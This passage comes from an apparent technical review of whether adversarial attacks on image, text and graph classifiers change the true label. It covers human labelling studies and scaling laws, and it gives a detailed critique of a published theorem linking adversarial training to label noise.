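Removing the invalid images barely changes the accuracy gap between the model and people, which is 16.75 percentage points on the full test set and 16.97 on the valid images. Wrong labels therefore explain about six points of the model's error but almost none of its gap with people. Of the model's 2,629 errors, 1,902 were on images that the raters could still recognise by the study's rule.

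The best published robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 appears to be 75.28%. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) reached it in *MeanSparse* by modifying the same WideResNet without retraining it. Their method replaces internal values close to their average with the average, which blocks many of the small variations that an attack exploits. The gain of 1.57 points is 157 test images, less than a quarter of the number judged invalid. Differences of this size between leading models are hard to interpret if several hundred of the labels are wrong.

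### The plateau near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues ran the human study to explain a prediction from their scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's loss to its size and the amount of training data. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images and fitted the test losses under attack. For synthetic images as good as real ones, one of their formulas is

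L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the model and dataset grow, which leaves a minimum loss of E = 0.48. The team then fitted a straight line to convert loss into robust accuracy:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

A loss of 0.48 corresponds to an accuracy of 89.8%, close to the estimated human accuracy of 90.46%. The scaling laws suggest that even reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end processors.

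The match is only approximate. Another of the study's formulas gives a minimum loss of E = 0.52, which corresponds to 86.8% accuracy on the same line. With synthetic images as good as those from one of the study's best generators, the minimum loss rises to about 0.56 and the accuracy falls to 83.8%. These accuracies are also for a PGD attack, against which models score about one point higher than against AutoAttack. All of them are extrapolated far beyond the data, since the best model in the study reached only about 74%.

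Invalid images are one possible cause of a minimum loss, but E includes every error that more parameters and data cannot remove. All the networks were WideResNets trained in much the same way, so some of that error could come from the architecture or the training method. The human estimate comes from images that AutoAttack made against a model with 73.71% robust accuracy. A model near the plateau would face different images, and if attacks on better models change the class more often, human accuracy on those images could be lower than 90%.

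### Why robust models give more convincing changes

Addepalli and colleagues argued that an attack on a robust network has to alter features that people also use. Adversarial training weakens the network's response to fainter patterns, so an attack is more effective when it adds the outline or texture of another animal.

The experiment with animal photographs by Gaziv and colleagues supports this explanation. Their 119 participants often chose the animal that an attack on a robust network had aimed for. The researchers also blended in real pictures of the target animal, with the same limit on the size of the change, but this had no effect on people's answers. The result therefore depended on which pixels the robust network's gradient picked out. Varying the viewing time between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference, so very short exposure does not explain the result.

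However, these perturbations were larger than those used on CIFAR-10. An ℓ2 perturbation of size 30, spread evenly over the 150,528 values in one of their photographs, changes each value by about 20 levels out of 255, while the limit for CIFAR-10 is 8. Gaziv and colleagues also found that networks trained with an ℓ∞ budget, the kind used for CIFAR-10, were much less effective at steering people towards a chosen animal. The deceptive images of Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that the effect still occurs with ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, even when people can take their time.

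Robust networks and people can respond to some of the same features but place the boundary between classes differently. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,008 generated images in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. An algorithm adjusted the input to an image generator until two robust ImageNet classifiers assigned the resulting image to different classes with high confidence, such as lion and race car. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, and each image received ten answers.

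On images made so that two classifiers would disagree, each of the four classifiers matched people's answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average must be 50%, because a person who agrees with one classifier must disagree with the other, so the result shows only that none of the four was consistently closer to people. A comparison with 17 other robust models is more informative because none of them was used to make the images. These models agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

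An image that fools a robust model has therefore not necessarily changed class for people. On CIFAR-10, the model and most of the raters chose the same wrong class for only about 11% of the model's failures.

### What a direct measurement would take

With three people per image, the share choosing any class can only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1, which is too coarse to measure a shift from, say, 0.95 to 0.80. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected enough answers to estimate label distributions for clean images. Their dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 judgments on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, between 47 and 63 per image. The 2,571 participants each labelled 200 images, with an obvious image every 20 trials to check their attention. Paying each participant $1.50 cost about $3,900 in total.

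CIFAR-10H provides an estimate of P(Y|x) for every clean test image. Estimating P(Y|x′) would require collecting a similar number of answers on the attacked versions in the same way. The total variation distance between the two estimates would then measure how far the attack had shifted the label distribution for each image, including shifts that leave the most likely class unchanged. Researchers would need to attack a random sample of images instead of keeping only those that fooled the model.

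Even 51 answers per image leave some sampling error. If the true distribution is 0.8 for one class and 0.2 for another both before and after the attack, two samples of 51 answers will differ by about 0.06 on average. Without a correction, an attack that had no effect on people's answers would appear to cause a small mismatch on uncertain images. A second set of answers on the clean images would show how much of the measured distance is due to chance.

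Measuring the effect on training would also require perturbed training images from several stages of training, because the attack changes as the model improves. The attacks used in training are weaker than AutoAttack, so they may produce fewer invalid images. Bartoldson and colleagues applied their ten-step training attack to a test image of a horse, and people saw the result as a horse, a dog or a mixture of the two. They describe this evidence as preliminary and suggest removing invalid images during training as well as from the benchmark. They trained their own model with TRADES, which would not have copied the hard label "horse" to the perturbed image.

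## Text and graph attacks that change the correct answer

Replacing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so label mismatch is easier to find in text than in photographs. Several groups have asked people to label attacked texts. Graphs are too abstract for people to label, but researchers can generate artificial graphs whose correct labels they can calculate after an attack.

### When a synonym reverses a review

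Attacks on language models often replace words with supposed synonyms until the model changes its answer. TextFooler, a widely used attack, starts with the words that most influence the prediction. It takes substitutes from a word embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers so that related words have similar lists.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a film review that says the filmmakers "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". The TextFooler attack changed this to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". "Sappy" is related to "romantic" and "motorbike" to "ride", but the praise has become a complaint. The language model BERT classified the original as positive and the altered version as negative. The attack counts as successful because BERT's answer no longer matches the label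 copied from the original, though most readers would probably agree with BERT. Training on this example with the copied label would teach a model to treat "baffling" and "sappy" as praise.

How well a word-substitution attack preserves meaning depends heavily on how similar a substitute has to be. TextFooler accepts substitutes with a cosine similarity as low as 0.5 (1 means that the two words have the same direction in the embedding). Morris and colleagues asked ten people per example whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and another attack, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70. The researchers then raised TextFooler's minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for whole texts, and added a grammar checker. Ratings rose to about 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%, depending on the dataset.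 The grammar checker accounted for less than two percentage points of the fall, so most of the original successes relied on loose similarity limits.

Morris and colleagues also added attacked film reviews to BERT's training data. They don't mention relabelling them, so the reviews presumably kept their original labels. TextFooler's examples slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, while those from the stricter attack slightly raised it. Neither set made the model noticeably more robust. More wrong labels among TextFooler's examples could explain the difference in accuracy, but so could their larger number (7,382 against 825) or their additional grammatical errors. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) raises the same concern about training, after a human evaluation found that several attacks partly "cheat" by reversing the true sentiment.

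### How often readers give a different label

A change in meaning does not always change the label. A bad review of a film remains negative if "film" is changed to "book". Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, therefore asked 378 participants to label reviews as positive or negative. Each participant judged five attacked and five untouched reviews. The attacked reviews came from nine word-based attacks, and a model had misclassified all of these reviews.

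| Reviews | Answers matching the original label |
|---|---|
| Untouched | 88.8% |
| All attacks | 71.9% |
| IGA | 87.5% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% |
| FGA | 84.2% |
| PWWS | 74.8% |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% |
| PSO | 63.5% |
| CLARE | 55.4% |
| BAE | 55.4% |

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put 28.14% of attacked texts in a different class. That figure includes ordinary disagreement, since 11.22% of answers on untouched reviews also differed from the dataset's label. The attacks account for the remaining roughly 17 percentage points.

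These 17 points also give a minimum for the average label mismatch. With only two classes, the total variation distance between two label distributions equals the change in the probability of either class. If people's answers represent the true distribution, the average probability of the original label fell from about 0.89 to 0.72, so the average distance is at least 0.17. It could be larger, because increases and decreases in that probability partly cancel in the average. The estimate also assumes that the untouched reviews were similar to the original versions of the attacked reviews, which participants did not see in this part of the survey.

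The TextFooler results show why meaning ratings are a poor substitute for labels. Its examples scored badly on preserved meaning in both studies, yet readers gave them the original label almost as often as they did for unaltered reviews. Readers chose the original label less often for BAE, CLARE and BERTAttack, which all choose words with a masked language model. Such a model predicts which words could fill a gap, and "good" and "bad" can fill many of the same gaps. For BAE and CLARE, readers matched the original label only slightly more often than chance. The average doesn't show whether most of these reviews had become ambiguous or about half had clearly changed sentiment.

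Some attacks altered up to 40% of a text, but changing more words did not make readers more likely to choose a different label. Limiting the number of changed words therefore gives little protection against label mismatch, because one badly chosen word can change the correct label.

### What AdvGLUE's 90% includes

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) reported a much higher figure in *Adversarial GLUE*, which introduced AdvGLUE, a benchmark of attacked examples from five language tasks. They said that around 90% of the examples generated by existing attacks changed the meaning or misled human annotators. Their filtering figures do not support this, because automatic filters removed most of the examples before anyone read them.

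An example had to fool all three models used to build the benchmark, and a word-based attack could change at most 15% of the words. Five trained annotators then labelled each remaining example, and Wang and colleagues kept it if at least four chose the original label. The following breakdown averages their filter rates for five word-based attacks across the five tasks.

| What happened to the example | Share of successful attacks |
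|---|---|
| Did not fool all three models | 54.6% |
| Had too many changed words | 25.9% |
| Annotators did not agree | 7.7% |
| Annotators agreed on a different label | 4.6% |
| Kept | 7.2% |

Annotators saw about 19.5% of the examples and rejected 63% of those, or about 12.3% of the total. They agreed on a new label for 23% of the examples they saw. The rejection rate for the examples they never saw could be higher or lower. An example that fools only one model can still have the right label, and so can one with many changed words. Requiring an example to fool three models probably favours texts whose meaning has changed, while removing heavily altered texts probably has the opposite effect.

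Some of the rejections also reflect ordinary disagreement among annotators. On untouched examples, individual annotators were right 89.2% of the time for sentiment and 80.4% for MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If their mistakes were independent, about 9% of the untouched sentiment examples and 25% of the MNLI ones would fail the four-vote rule. Annotators rejected 53% of the attacked sentiment examples and 71% of the attacked MNLI examples, so the attacks made many labels unreliable.

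How often the label changed depended heavily on the type of edit. On the sentiment task, annotators agreed on a different label for 4% of the examples they saw from TextBugger, which inserts typing errors, and 25% of those from SememePSO, which finds substitutes in a knowledge base of word meanings. Readers can usually work out what a misspelled word was meant to be, but they have no reason to suspect that a correctly spelled word is wrong.

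Human filtering does not remove every bad label. In one published AdvGLUE example, the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. The first question was originally whether someone could learn mixed martial arts at 26, and the second was whether they could at 24, so the label was "not equivalent". The attack rephrased the first question and changed 26 to 24. Both questions are now about the same age, but the label is still "not equivalent".

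More recent attack papers often rely on small or automated checks. *Q-FAKER* (2025) used four human evaluators. *LBA* (2026) used GPT-4o to check whether attacks had changed the original meaning, and the scores for one earlier method ranged from 62% to 93% across datasets. Automated checks can miss obvious failures. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) describes attacks on large language models in which many altered texts kept only fragments of the original, yet a checker based on Llama rated them highly similar.

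### Graphs with a known correct label

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as scientific papers joined by citations. A graph neural network predicts a node's class, such as a paper's subject, from the node's own features and its neighbours. An attack adds or removes edges to change that prediction. The attack's budget usually limits how many edges it can change, but many nodes have only a few edges, so a small budget can replace most of a node's neighbours.

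Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, studied this with a contextual stochastic block model, which is a recipe for generating artificial graphs:

1. Give each node one of two classes at random.
2. Draw its features from a bell-shaped distribution centred on the average for its class.
3. Join each pair of nodes with probability p if they share a class and probability q if they do not.

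The graphs have 1,000 nodes, with p = 0.63% and q = 0.15% to match Cora, a real citation network. A typical node then has about three neighbours from its own class and one from the other. The distance between the class averages, K, controls how informative the features are. At K = 1, the best possible classifier is right 68.4% of the time using features alone and 91.7% of the time using the edges as well.

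Because the model that generates the graphs is known, the best possible classifier, called the Bayes classifier, is also known. It picks the most probable class given the features, the edges and the other nodes' labels. Every arrangement of edges can occur under this model, so P(Y|x′) is defined even after an attack, whereas it may not be for a perturbed photograph.

A small example shows how quickly the correct class can change. Call the classes A and B, and suppose a node has a neighbours in A and b in B. If the classes are equally large, the odds of A against B are approximately

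(odds from the features) × (p/q)^(a − b)

Here p/q is 4.2, so each extra neighbour in A multiplies the odds of A over B by about four. Suppose a node has three neighbours in A, one in B, and features typical of A, which at K = 1 give odds of about 1.65 in favour of A. An attacker then adds edges from this node to nodes in B.

| Edges added | Odds of A against B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 97% |
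| 1 | 6.9 | 87% |
| 2 | 1.65 | 62% |
| 3 | 0.39 | 28% |

The most likely class changes with the third edge. After two edges it is still A, but the probability of A has fallen by 35 percentage points.

Gosch and colleagues made the same kind of change to every test node and counted how often the Bayes classifier's answer changed.

| Edges added | K = 0.5 | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
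| 1 | 11.2% | 9.1% | 4.4% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 31.2% | 25.7% | 14.1% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 53.8% | 46.8% | 28.8% | 5.1% |
| As many as the node already had | 60.0% | 55.4% | 39.6% | 9.0% |
| Two more than it already had | 100% | 99.4% | 80.5% | 24.8% |

Research on graph attacks commonly uses budgets of this size, which are often large enough to change the correct answer when the features carry little information about the class. At K = 4 the features are nearly sufficient on their own to identify the class, and the correct answer changes much less often. As with the hand-edited digits, these rates measure how often a deliberate attempt can change the correct answer within the budget. They exclude shifts in probability that do not change the most likely class.

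Some researchers have proposed keeping attacks unnoticeable by preserving the graph's degree distribution, which is the number of nodes with one edge, two edges and so on. Gosch and colleagues show that this does not ensure that the label stays correct. An attacker can take one edge between two nodes of class A and another between two nodes of class B, then swap their ends so that each edge joins an A to a B. This preserves every node's number of edges, and so the degree distribution, but after enough swaps the nodes' neighbours are evidence for a different class.

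One can reasonably object to calling the copied label wrong in these graphs, because the model assigns a node's class before drawing its edges, and an attacker who adds edges later does not change that class. For example, a biology paper is still about biology if someone adds false citations to physics papers. The Bayes classifier gives the best answer for a graph that arose without tampering. The copied label may therefore still describe the node correctly even though it no longer fits P(Y|x′).

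### Robustness past the point where the class changes

Gosch and colleagues call a network over-robust if it keeps its original, correct answer after the Bayes classifier's answer has changed. This is the graph counterpart of the invariance-based examples found in digits. To measure it, they count how many edge changes a network's prediction survives, divide by the node's number of edges and average over the nodes. They call this R(f). They then calculate R(f, g) in the same way but stop counting when the Bayes classifier g changes its answer. The over-robust share is

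1 − R(f, g) / R(f)

Suppose a network still predicts A for the node in the worked example after the node gains four edges to B. A was the most likely class for only two of those four changes, so the over-robust share for this node is 1 − 2/4, or 50%.

All the graph neural networks tested were over-robust when the edges mattered. For a graph convolutional network, a standard design, the share was 30.3% at K = 0.5 with a budget equal to the node's number of edges. That figure is for a weak attack that adds edges to the most similar nodes of the other class. With Nettack, a stronger attack that targets the network's weaknesses, the share fell to 11.4%, because the network's prediction more often changed before the correct class did. The choice of attack can also change which networks look most robust. Under strong attacks, the usual ranking agreed with one that took the correct class into account,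 but under weak attacks the two could differ considerably.

These networks had no adversarial training, so copied labels on attacked graphs cannot explain the result. A likelier cause is that the networks do not use the known labels of a new node's neighbours when they classify it, whereas the Bayes classifier does. Gosch and colleagues added this information through label propagation, which starts with the known labels and the network's predictions for the other nodes, then repeatedly blends each node's label with those of its neighbours. This reduced the over-robust share of the graph convolutional network from 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering its test accuracy.

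Gosch and colleagues could not measure over-robustness directly on real graphs, because nobody knows the Bayes classifier for them. They attacked a graph convolutional network on Cora-ML, another citation network, by joining papers to others from a single different class. For papers with only one edge, the median prediction stayed the same through more than ten added edges. Gosch and colleagues suspect over-robustness where predictions were hardest to change, but a paper's own features may indicate its subject clearly enough to justify keeping the original answer.

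## The proof that copied labels are noisy

Nobody has a Bayes classifier for photographs like the one Gosch and colleagues used on artificial graphs, so nobody can calculate how far an attack shifts the correct answer. Dong and colleagues (NeurIPS 2022) tried to prove that a shift must occur anyway. Their theorem gives a minimum for the share of wrong labels in an adversarially perturbed training set. Some later work takes the claim as given. *Soften to Defend* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) attributes the label noise in adversarial training mainly to a distribution mismatch and improper label assignment, and proposes a way of softening the labels in response.

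*One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) starts from the opposite assumption, that a valid attack never changes the correct label, and treats it as close to self-evident. It cites Bartoldson and colleagues for the principle that attacks should produce only valid examples. That principle only defines which attacks count, and the same researchers judged 727 attacked test images invalid. The assumption conflicts less with the work of Dong and colleagues than it seems to, because *One Stone, Two Birds* gives each input a single correct class, while Dong and colleagues work with the whole label distribution.

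### True labels as random draws

In the proof, the true label Y of an input x is drawn from P(Y|x), a distribution that a group of experts could in principle supply. The assigned label is the one recorded in the training set. Dong and colleagues assume that the true and assigned labels agree on clean data. The true label Y′ of the perturbed input x′ is drawn from P(Y′|x′).

The symbol p_e(D′) denotes the label noise in the perturbed set D′. Data quality, q(D), is the average true probability of the labelled class over the clean set D. It equals 1 if every clean label is certain.

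The proof depends on treating true labels as random draws. In the first version of the paper, *Double Descent in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) looked for perturbed training images whose most likely class had changed and found no sign of them. They inspected the CIFAR-10 images with the lowest estimated quality, and the perturbed versions looked slightly more ambiguous but still matched their labels. They also cited a measurement showing that the closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are about 50/255 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, six times the usual perturbation budget.

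That distance is weak evidence. It rules out turning one training image into another, but an image can change class without becoming a copy of a different photograph. The invalid test images suggest that this happens at 8/255, although they came from AutoAttack and an unusually robust model. Dong and colleagues claimed that the probabilities change, not that many images change class. In the symmetric example described earlier, an attack lowers a class's probability from 1 to 0.9, which counts as about 10% label noise.

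### Why a mismatch implies wrong labels

Lemma 4.2 turns the distance between two label distributions into a minimum share of wrong labels. Suppose the true label of one input has distribution P and its assigned label has distribution Q. Both labels can be class k with a probability of at most the smaller of P(k) and Q(k). Adding this up over the classes gives

Pr(labels agree) ≤ Σₖ min(P(k), Q(k)) = 1 − TV(P, Q)

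so the labels disagree with a probability of at least TV(P, Q). If P is (0.6, 0.4) and Q is (0.8, 0.2), for example, the smaller values add up to 0.8, and at least 20% of the labels must be wrong.

The actual noise can be much higher than this minimum. Two labels drawn independently in this example would disagree 44% of the time. Even with identical distributions of (0.5, 0.5), where the distance is 0, independent draws would disagree half the time.

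A finite training set can also have slightly more or less noise than expected, by chance. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of N independent yes-or-no outcomes is likely to stray from its expected value. With probability at least 1 − δ,

p_e(D′) ≥ E[TV(assigned distribution at x′, true distribution at x′)] − √(log(2/δ) / 2N)

For 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.006, so sampling weakens the bound by only about 0.6 percentage points.

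### How far one step moves the probabilities

The other half of the proof, Lemma 4.1, concerns an ideal attacker who knows the true label distribution. The attacker moves x a distance ε in the direction in which p(x), the true probability of the label y at x, falls fastest. Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the resulting shift, and the argument has four steps.

1. If p had a constant slope, it would fall by ε‖∇p(x)‖, where ‖∇p(x)‖ is the size of the gradient at x.
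2. The slope may flatten along the way. If σ_M is the largest curvature of p within the budget, this reduces the fall by at most ½ε²σ_M.
3. The total variation distance between the distributions at x and x′ is at least half the fall in p. (It is in fact at least the whole fall, because the other classes gain everything that y loses, so the factor of ½ is more cautious than necessary.)
4. The slope at x must be steep enough for p to matter. Let x* be a point where p equals 1. Since p cannot go higher, its slope there is zero. If the curvature between the two points is at least σ_m, the slope at x is at least σ_m times the distance from x to x*. If the slope is never steeper than L, that distance is at least (1 − p(x))/L. Hence ‖∇p(x)‖ ≥ (1 − p(x))σ_m/L.

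Together these steps give

TV(P(Y|x), P(Y′|x′)) ≥ (ε/2)(1 − p(x))σ_m/L − (ε²/4)σ_M

Dong and colleagues then treat the copied labels at x′ as having the distribution P(Y|x). Averaging the shift over the data and subtracting the sampling error gives Theorem 4.3:

p_e(D′) ≥ (ε/2)(1 − q(D))σ_m/L − (ε²/4)σ_M − √(log(2/δ) / 2N)

The positive term grows with the budget ε and with the average uncertainty of the clean labels, 1 − q(D), so for small ε the theorem predicts more noise from larger budgets and from lower-quality data. Beyond ε = (1 − q(D))σ_m/(Lσ_M) the right-hand side falls again, and at twice that value it is negative and gives no information. Regardless of the theorem, an ideal attacker does at least as much damage with a larger budget, because the larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows.

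### A two-class example

Suppose two equally common classes differ in a single measurement x. In each class, x has a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for class 1 and on −1 for class 2. The true probability of class 1 is then

P(Y=1|x) = sigmoid(2x) = 1/(1 + e^(−2x))

and the boundary between the classes is at x = 0. An attack on an input labelled class 1 moves it left, towards the boundary.

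A shift of 0.5 moves an input at x = 1 to x = 0.5, and the probability of class 1 falls from 0.881 to 0.731, a mismatch of 0.150. The same shift moves an input at x = 3 to x = 2.5, and the probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.993, a mismatch of 0.004. The table below gives the mismatch for three starting points and three budgets.

| Starting point | Probability of class 1 | Shift of 0.25 | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 1 |
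|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 0.881 | 0.063 | 0.150 | 0.381 |
| x = 2 | 0.982 | 0.011 | 0.029 | 0.101 |
| x = 3 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.016 |

The slope of this curve is 2p(1 − p), which is close to 2(1 − p) when p is near 1. The curve is therefore flatter around clearer inputs, so the same step changes their label distribution less. A shift of 0.5 causes about 35 times as much mismatch at x = 1 as at x = 3.

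These figures leave out the mismatch that a hard label has before the attack, which is 0.119 at x = 1.

### Clean labels that are certain

When every clean label is certain, 1 − q(D) is zero and the lower bound in Theorem 4.3 is negative, so the theorem does not guarantee any label noise. The paper's symmetric example also starts from a certain label but has 10% noise, which the theorem cannot explain.

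When p(x) = 1, p is at its maximum, so if p is smooth, its gradient at x is zero. A small step then lowers p only through curvature, by an amount of order ε², which the proof does not include in the attack's effect. This drop can still be large if p falls sharply around x. The ideal attack is also not well defined at x, because a zero gradient has no direction.

For CIFAR-10, the first version of the paper assumes that most clean images have a data quality close to 1. If q(D) were 0.95, the positive term in the theorem would be a twentieth of its value for completely uncertain labels. Most of the noise that the theorem can guarantee therefore comes from a minority of ambiguous images.

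### The curvature condition

Step 4 has a more serious fault. Dong and colleagues require σ_m, the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), to be positive. A function whose Hessian has only positive eigenvalues curves upwards in every direction. But p reaches its highest possible value at x*, so it cannot curve upwards there.

The condition applies only within ε of x, and x* may lie further away. This avoids the contradiction but leaves a gap in the proof, because step 4 relies on the curvature along the whole path from x to x*. If p curved upwards along that whole path, it would be lowest at x*, where it is flat, so p(x) would have to be at least 1. The argument would then hold only where the label is certain and the guaranteed mismatch is zero.

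Reading σ_m as the smallest singular value does repair the step, at a price. The singular values of a Hessian are the absolute values of its eigenvalues, so p may curve downwards. At the maximum x* the eigenvalues must then all be negative. If the second derivatives are continuous and the condition holds along the whole path, no eigenvalue can pass through zero, so all of them are still negative at x. If the condition also holds throughout the budget, p curves downwards during the attack, which makes the fall larger. The correction in ε² and the factor of ½ can both go, and the bound becomes simpler and stronger:

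TV(P(Y|x), P(Y′|x′)) ≥ ε(1 − p(x))σ_m/L

The proof guarantees a mismatch only if p curves in every direction. Suppose we give the two-class example a second measurement that is unrelated to the class. Changing it leaves p the same, so the curvature in that direction is zero. This makes σ_m and the guaranteed mismatch zero, although the real mismatch at x = 1 is still 0.150. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and some combinations of changes to them probably don't affect the probability of its class.

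Even with one measurement, the example violates the proof's assumptions, because the sigmoid never reaches 1 and so x* does not exist. If we use the formulas anyway, with absolute values for the curvature, the original bound at x = 1 is 0.006 for a shift of 0.1, while the real mismatch is 0.023. For a shift of 0.5, the original bound is −0.012, the simpler bound is 0.025, and the real mismatch is 0.150.

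The first version of the paper starts from a better assumption, that the slope of p is proportional to 1 − p when p is close to 1. Dong and colleagues checked this on a mixture of bell-shaped distributions, and the two-class example satisfies it, since the slope there is 2p(1 − p). The assumption needs no point x*, and irrelevant measurements do no harm. For a shift of 0.5 from x = 1, multiplying the slope by the shift gives a guaranteed mismatch of 0.105, much closer to the real 0.150. The link between noise and data quality follows easily, but it is built into the assumption, which nobody has verified for photographs.

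The bound describes a step of Euclidean length ε, whereas attacks on CIFAR-10 usually let every pixel value change by up to ε. Such a step can be √3,072, or about 55, times longer. This multiplies the positive term by at most 55 but can multiply the negative ε² term by 3,072, so the original bound gives no information except at very small budgets.

### The attack depends on the label

The proof joins its two halves by setting the distribution of copied labels at x′ equal to P(Y|x). But the attack perturbs each input to increase the loss on that input's label, so identical inputs with different labels end up at different points.

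In the two-class example, 88% of the inputs at x = 1 belong to class 1, and the attack moves them left to 0.5. It moves the other 12%, which belong to class 2, right to 1.5. It also moves the class 2 inputs at x = 0 right to 0.5. With the bell-shaped distributions above, 62% of the copied labels at 0.5 are class 1, compared with a true probability of 73%. The mismatch at 0.5 is therefore 0.11, rather than the 0.15 obtained by comparing the true probabilities at x = 1 and x = 0.5.

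At x = 2.5 the difference is much larger. Perturbation moves class 1 inputs there from x = 3 and a few class 2 inputs from x = 2. Only 92% of the copied labels are class 1, while the true probability is 99.3%, so the mismatch is 0.07 instead of 0.004. Most of the contrast between clear and unclear inputs disappears.

The problem goes away if each training label is the more likely class, because no class 2 labels then occur at x = 2. But the proof also requires the clean labels to follow P(Y|x), and these labels do not. Both requirements hold only when the clean labels are certain, and the theorem guarantees nothing in that case.

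### Attacks made with a trained model

Real attacks follow the gradient of a trained model f, not of the true label distribution. To cover them, Dong and colleagues apply the argument of Lemma 4.1 to the model's own predictions and then use the triangle inequality:

true shift ≥ shift in the model's predictions − model's error at x − model's error at x′

Each "error" is the total variation distance between the model's prediction and the true label distribution. Suppose an attack lowers the model's probability for "cat" from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises "dog" by the same amount. If the model's error is at most 0.05 on both the original and perturbed inputs, the true distribution must have shifted by at least 0.2. If the error is 0.15 on both, the lower bound on the shift is zero.

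The model therefore has to be accurate at x′, a point the attack chose to mislead it. An undefended network's probability for "cat" might fall from 0.99 to 0.01 after a change that no person notices. Its error at x′ is then nearly as large as the shift in its prediction, so we can't infer anything about the true label from that shift. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiments with animal photographs, perturbations made with a standard network likewise rarely changed people's answers.

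Lemma 4.4 tries to guarantee that a trained model is accurate enough. It divides the N training inputs into groups, each small enough to fit in a ball of radius ρε. The number of balls, written N_ρε, is called the covering number. If many inputs fall in a group, the average of their labels is close to the true label distribution nearby. A model that fits the training data as well as its smoothness allows will predict something close to that average. For K classes, the lemma limits the model's error, with probability at least 1 − δ, to

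√(κN_ρε K log(2/δ) / 2N) + ((3/2 − 1/K)L_f + L)ρε

Here L_f limits how fast the model's predictions can change, and L limits how fast the true probabilities can change. The constant κ sets how much of the data the lemma covers. With κ = 2, the lemma applies to at least half of the training inputs and to points within ε of them.

One line of the printed derivation seems to be missing a factor of K. Restoring it would change 3/2 − 1/K to K − 1/2, which for ten classes is a change from 1.4 to 9.5.

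Theorem 4.5 subtracts this error twice, once for x and once for x′, along with the sampling error:

p_e(D′) ≥ ε[(1 − E f(x)_y)σ_m/(2L_f) − 2ρ((3/2 − 1/K)L_f + L)] − (ε²/4)σ_M − ξ√(log(2/δ) / 2N)

Here f(x)_y is the probability the model assigns to label y, σ_m and σ_M now describe the curvature of the model's output, and ξ = 1 + √(4κN_ρε K). The bound holds with probability at least 1 − 3δ.

Small groups need many balls, and the number grows very fast with dimension. Covering the range of one pixel value takes 16 intervals that each extend 8/255 on either side of a centre. Ten pixel values take about 10¹² such cells, and the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image take about 10³⁷⁰⁰. Photographs occupy only a small part of that space, and the proof never needs more groups than there are training images. But with one image per group, the average label gives almost no information about the true distribution.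 For ten classes, κ = 2 and δ = 0.05, the error subtracted from the noise exceeds 1 unless the groups contain about 150 images each on average. With smaller groups, the theorem therefore guarantees nothing, because label noise is a share between 0 and 1.

Larger groups do not solve the problem, because they increase the terms that contain ρ. The slope inequality in step 4 implies that (1 − f(x)_y)σ_m/L_f cannot exceed L_f, the steepest slope the model is allowed. The positive part of the bracket is therefore at most L_f/2. For ten classes, the bracket can be positive only if ρ is below about 0.18, even with the published constant. At a budget of 8/255, each group would have to fit within about 1.4/255 of its centre. CIFAR-10 does not contain 150 near-identical copies of each photograph, so Theorem 4.5 does not guarantee any label noise there. When ρ is 1 or more, the theorem's lower bound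 is negative in any number of dimensions.

The lemma also assumes that the training labels follow the true distribution. In adversarial training, the model learns from copied labels at perturbed inputs, which are the labels the theorem is supposed to show are wrong. A model that fits them well would reproduce the copied distribution. Dong and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that the predictions may approximate the true distribution poorly without careful regularisation during training.

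Both theorems also need Dong and colleagues' assumption that a smooth true label distribution exists at x′, even where natural images never occur. Smoothness supports the lower bound on the mismatch, but it also limits how large the mismatch can be, since probabilities that change slowly cannot change much within a small budget. The assumption is consistent with probabilities that change by at most 0.01 within 8/255, in which case the attack can add very little mismatch, and with probabilities that can change by 0.3, in which case copied labels may be badly wrong.

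## Robust overfitting as an effect of noisy labels

Dong and colleagues rely on experiments as well as theorems, and the theorems do not guarantee any label noise on CIFAR-10. After a certain point, further adversarial training makes a model less robust on new images, a problem called robust overfitting that is rare in ordinary training. Wrong labels can cause similar damage in ordinary training, so Dong and colleagues proposed that robust overfitting is caused by copying labels from the original images to the perturbed ones. Other researchers attribute it to the learning rate or to the natural images.

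### Robust accuracy falls as training continues

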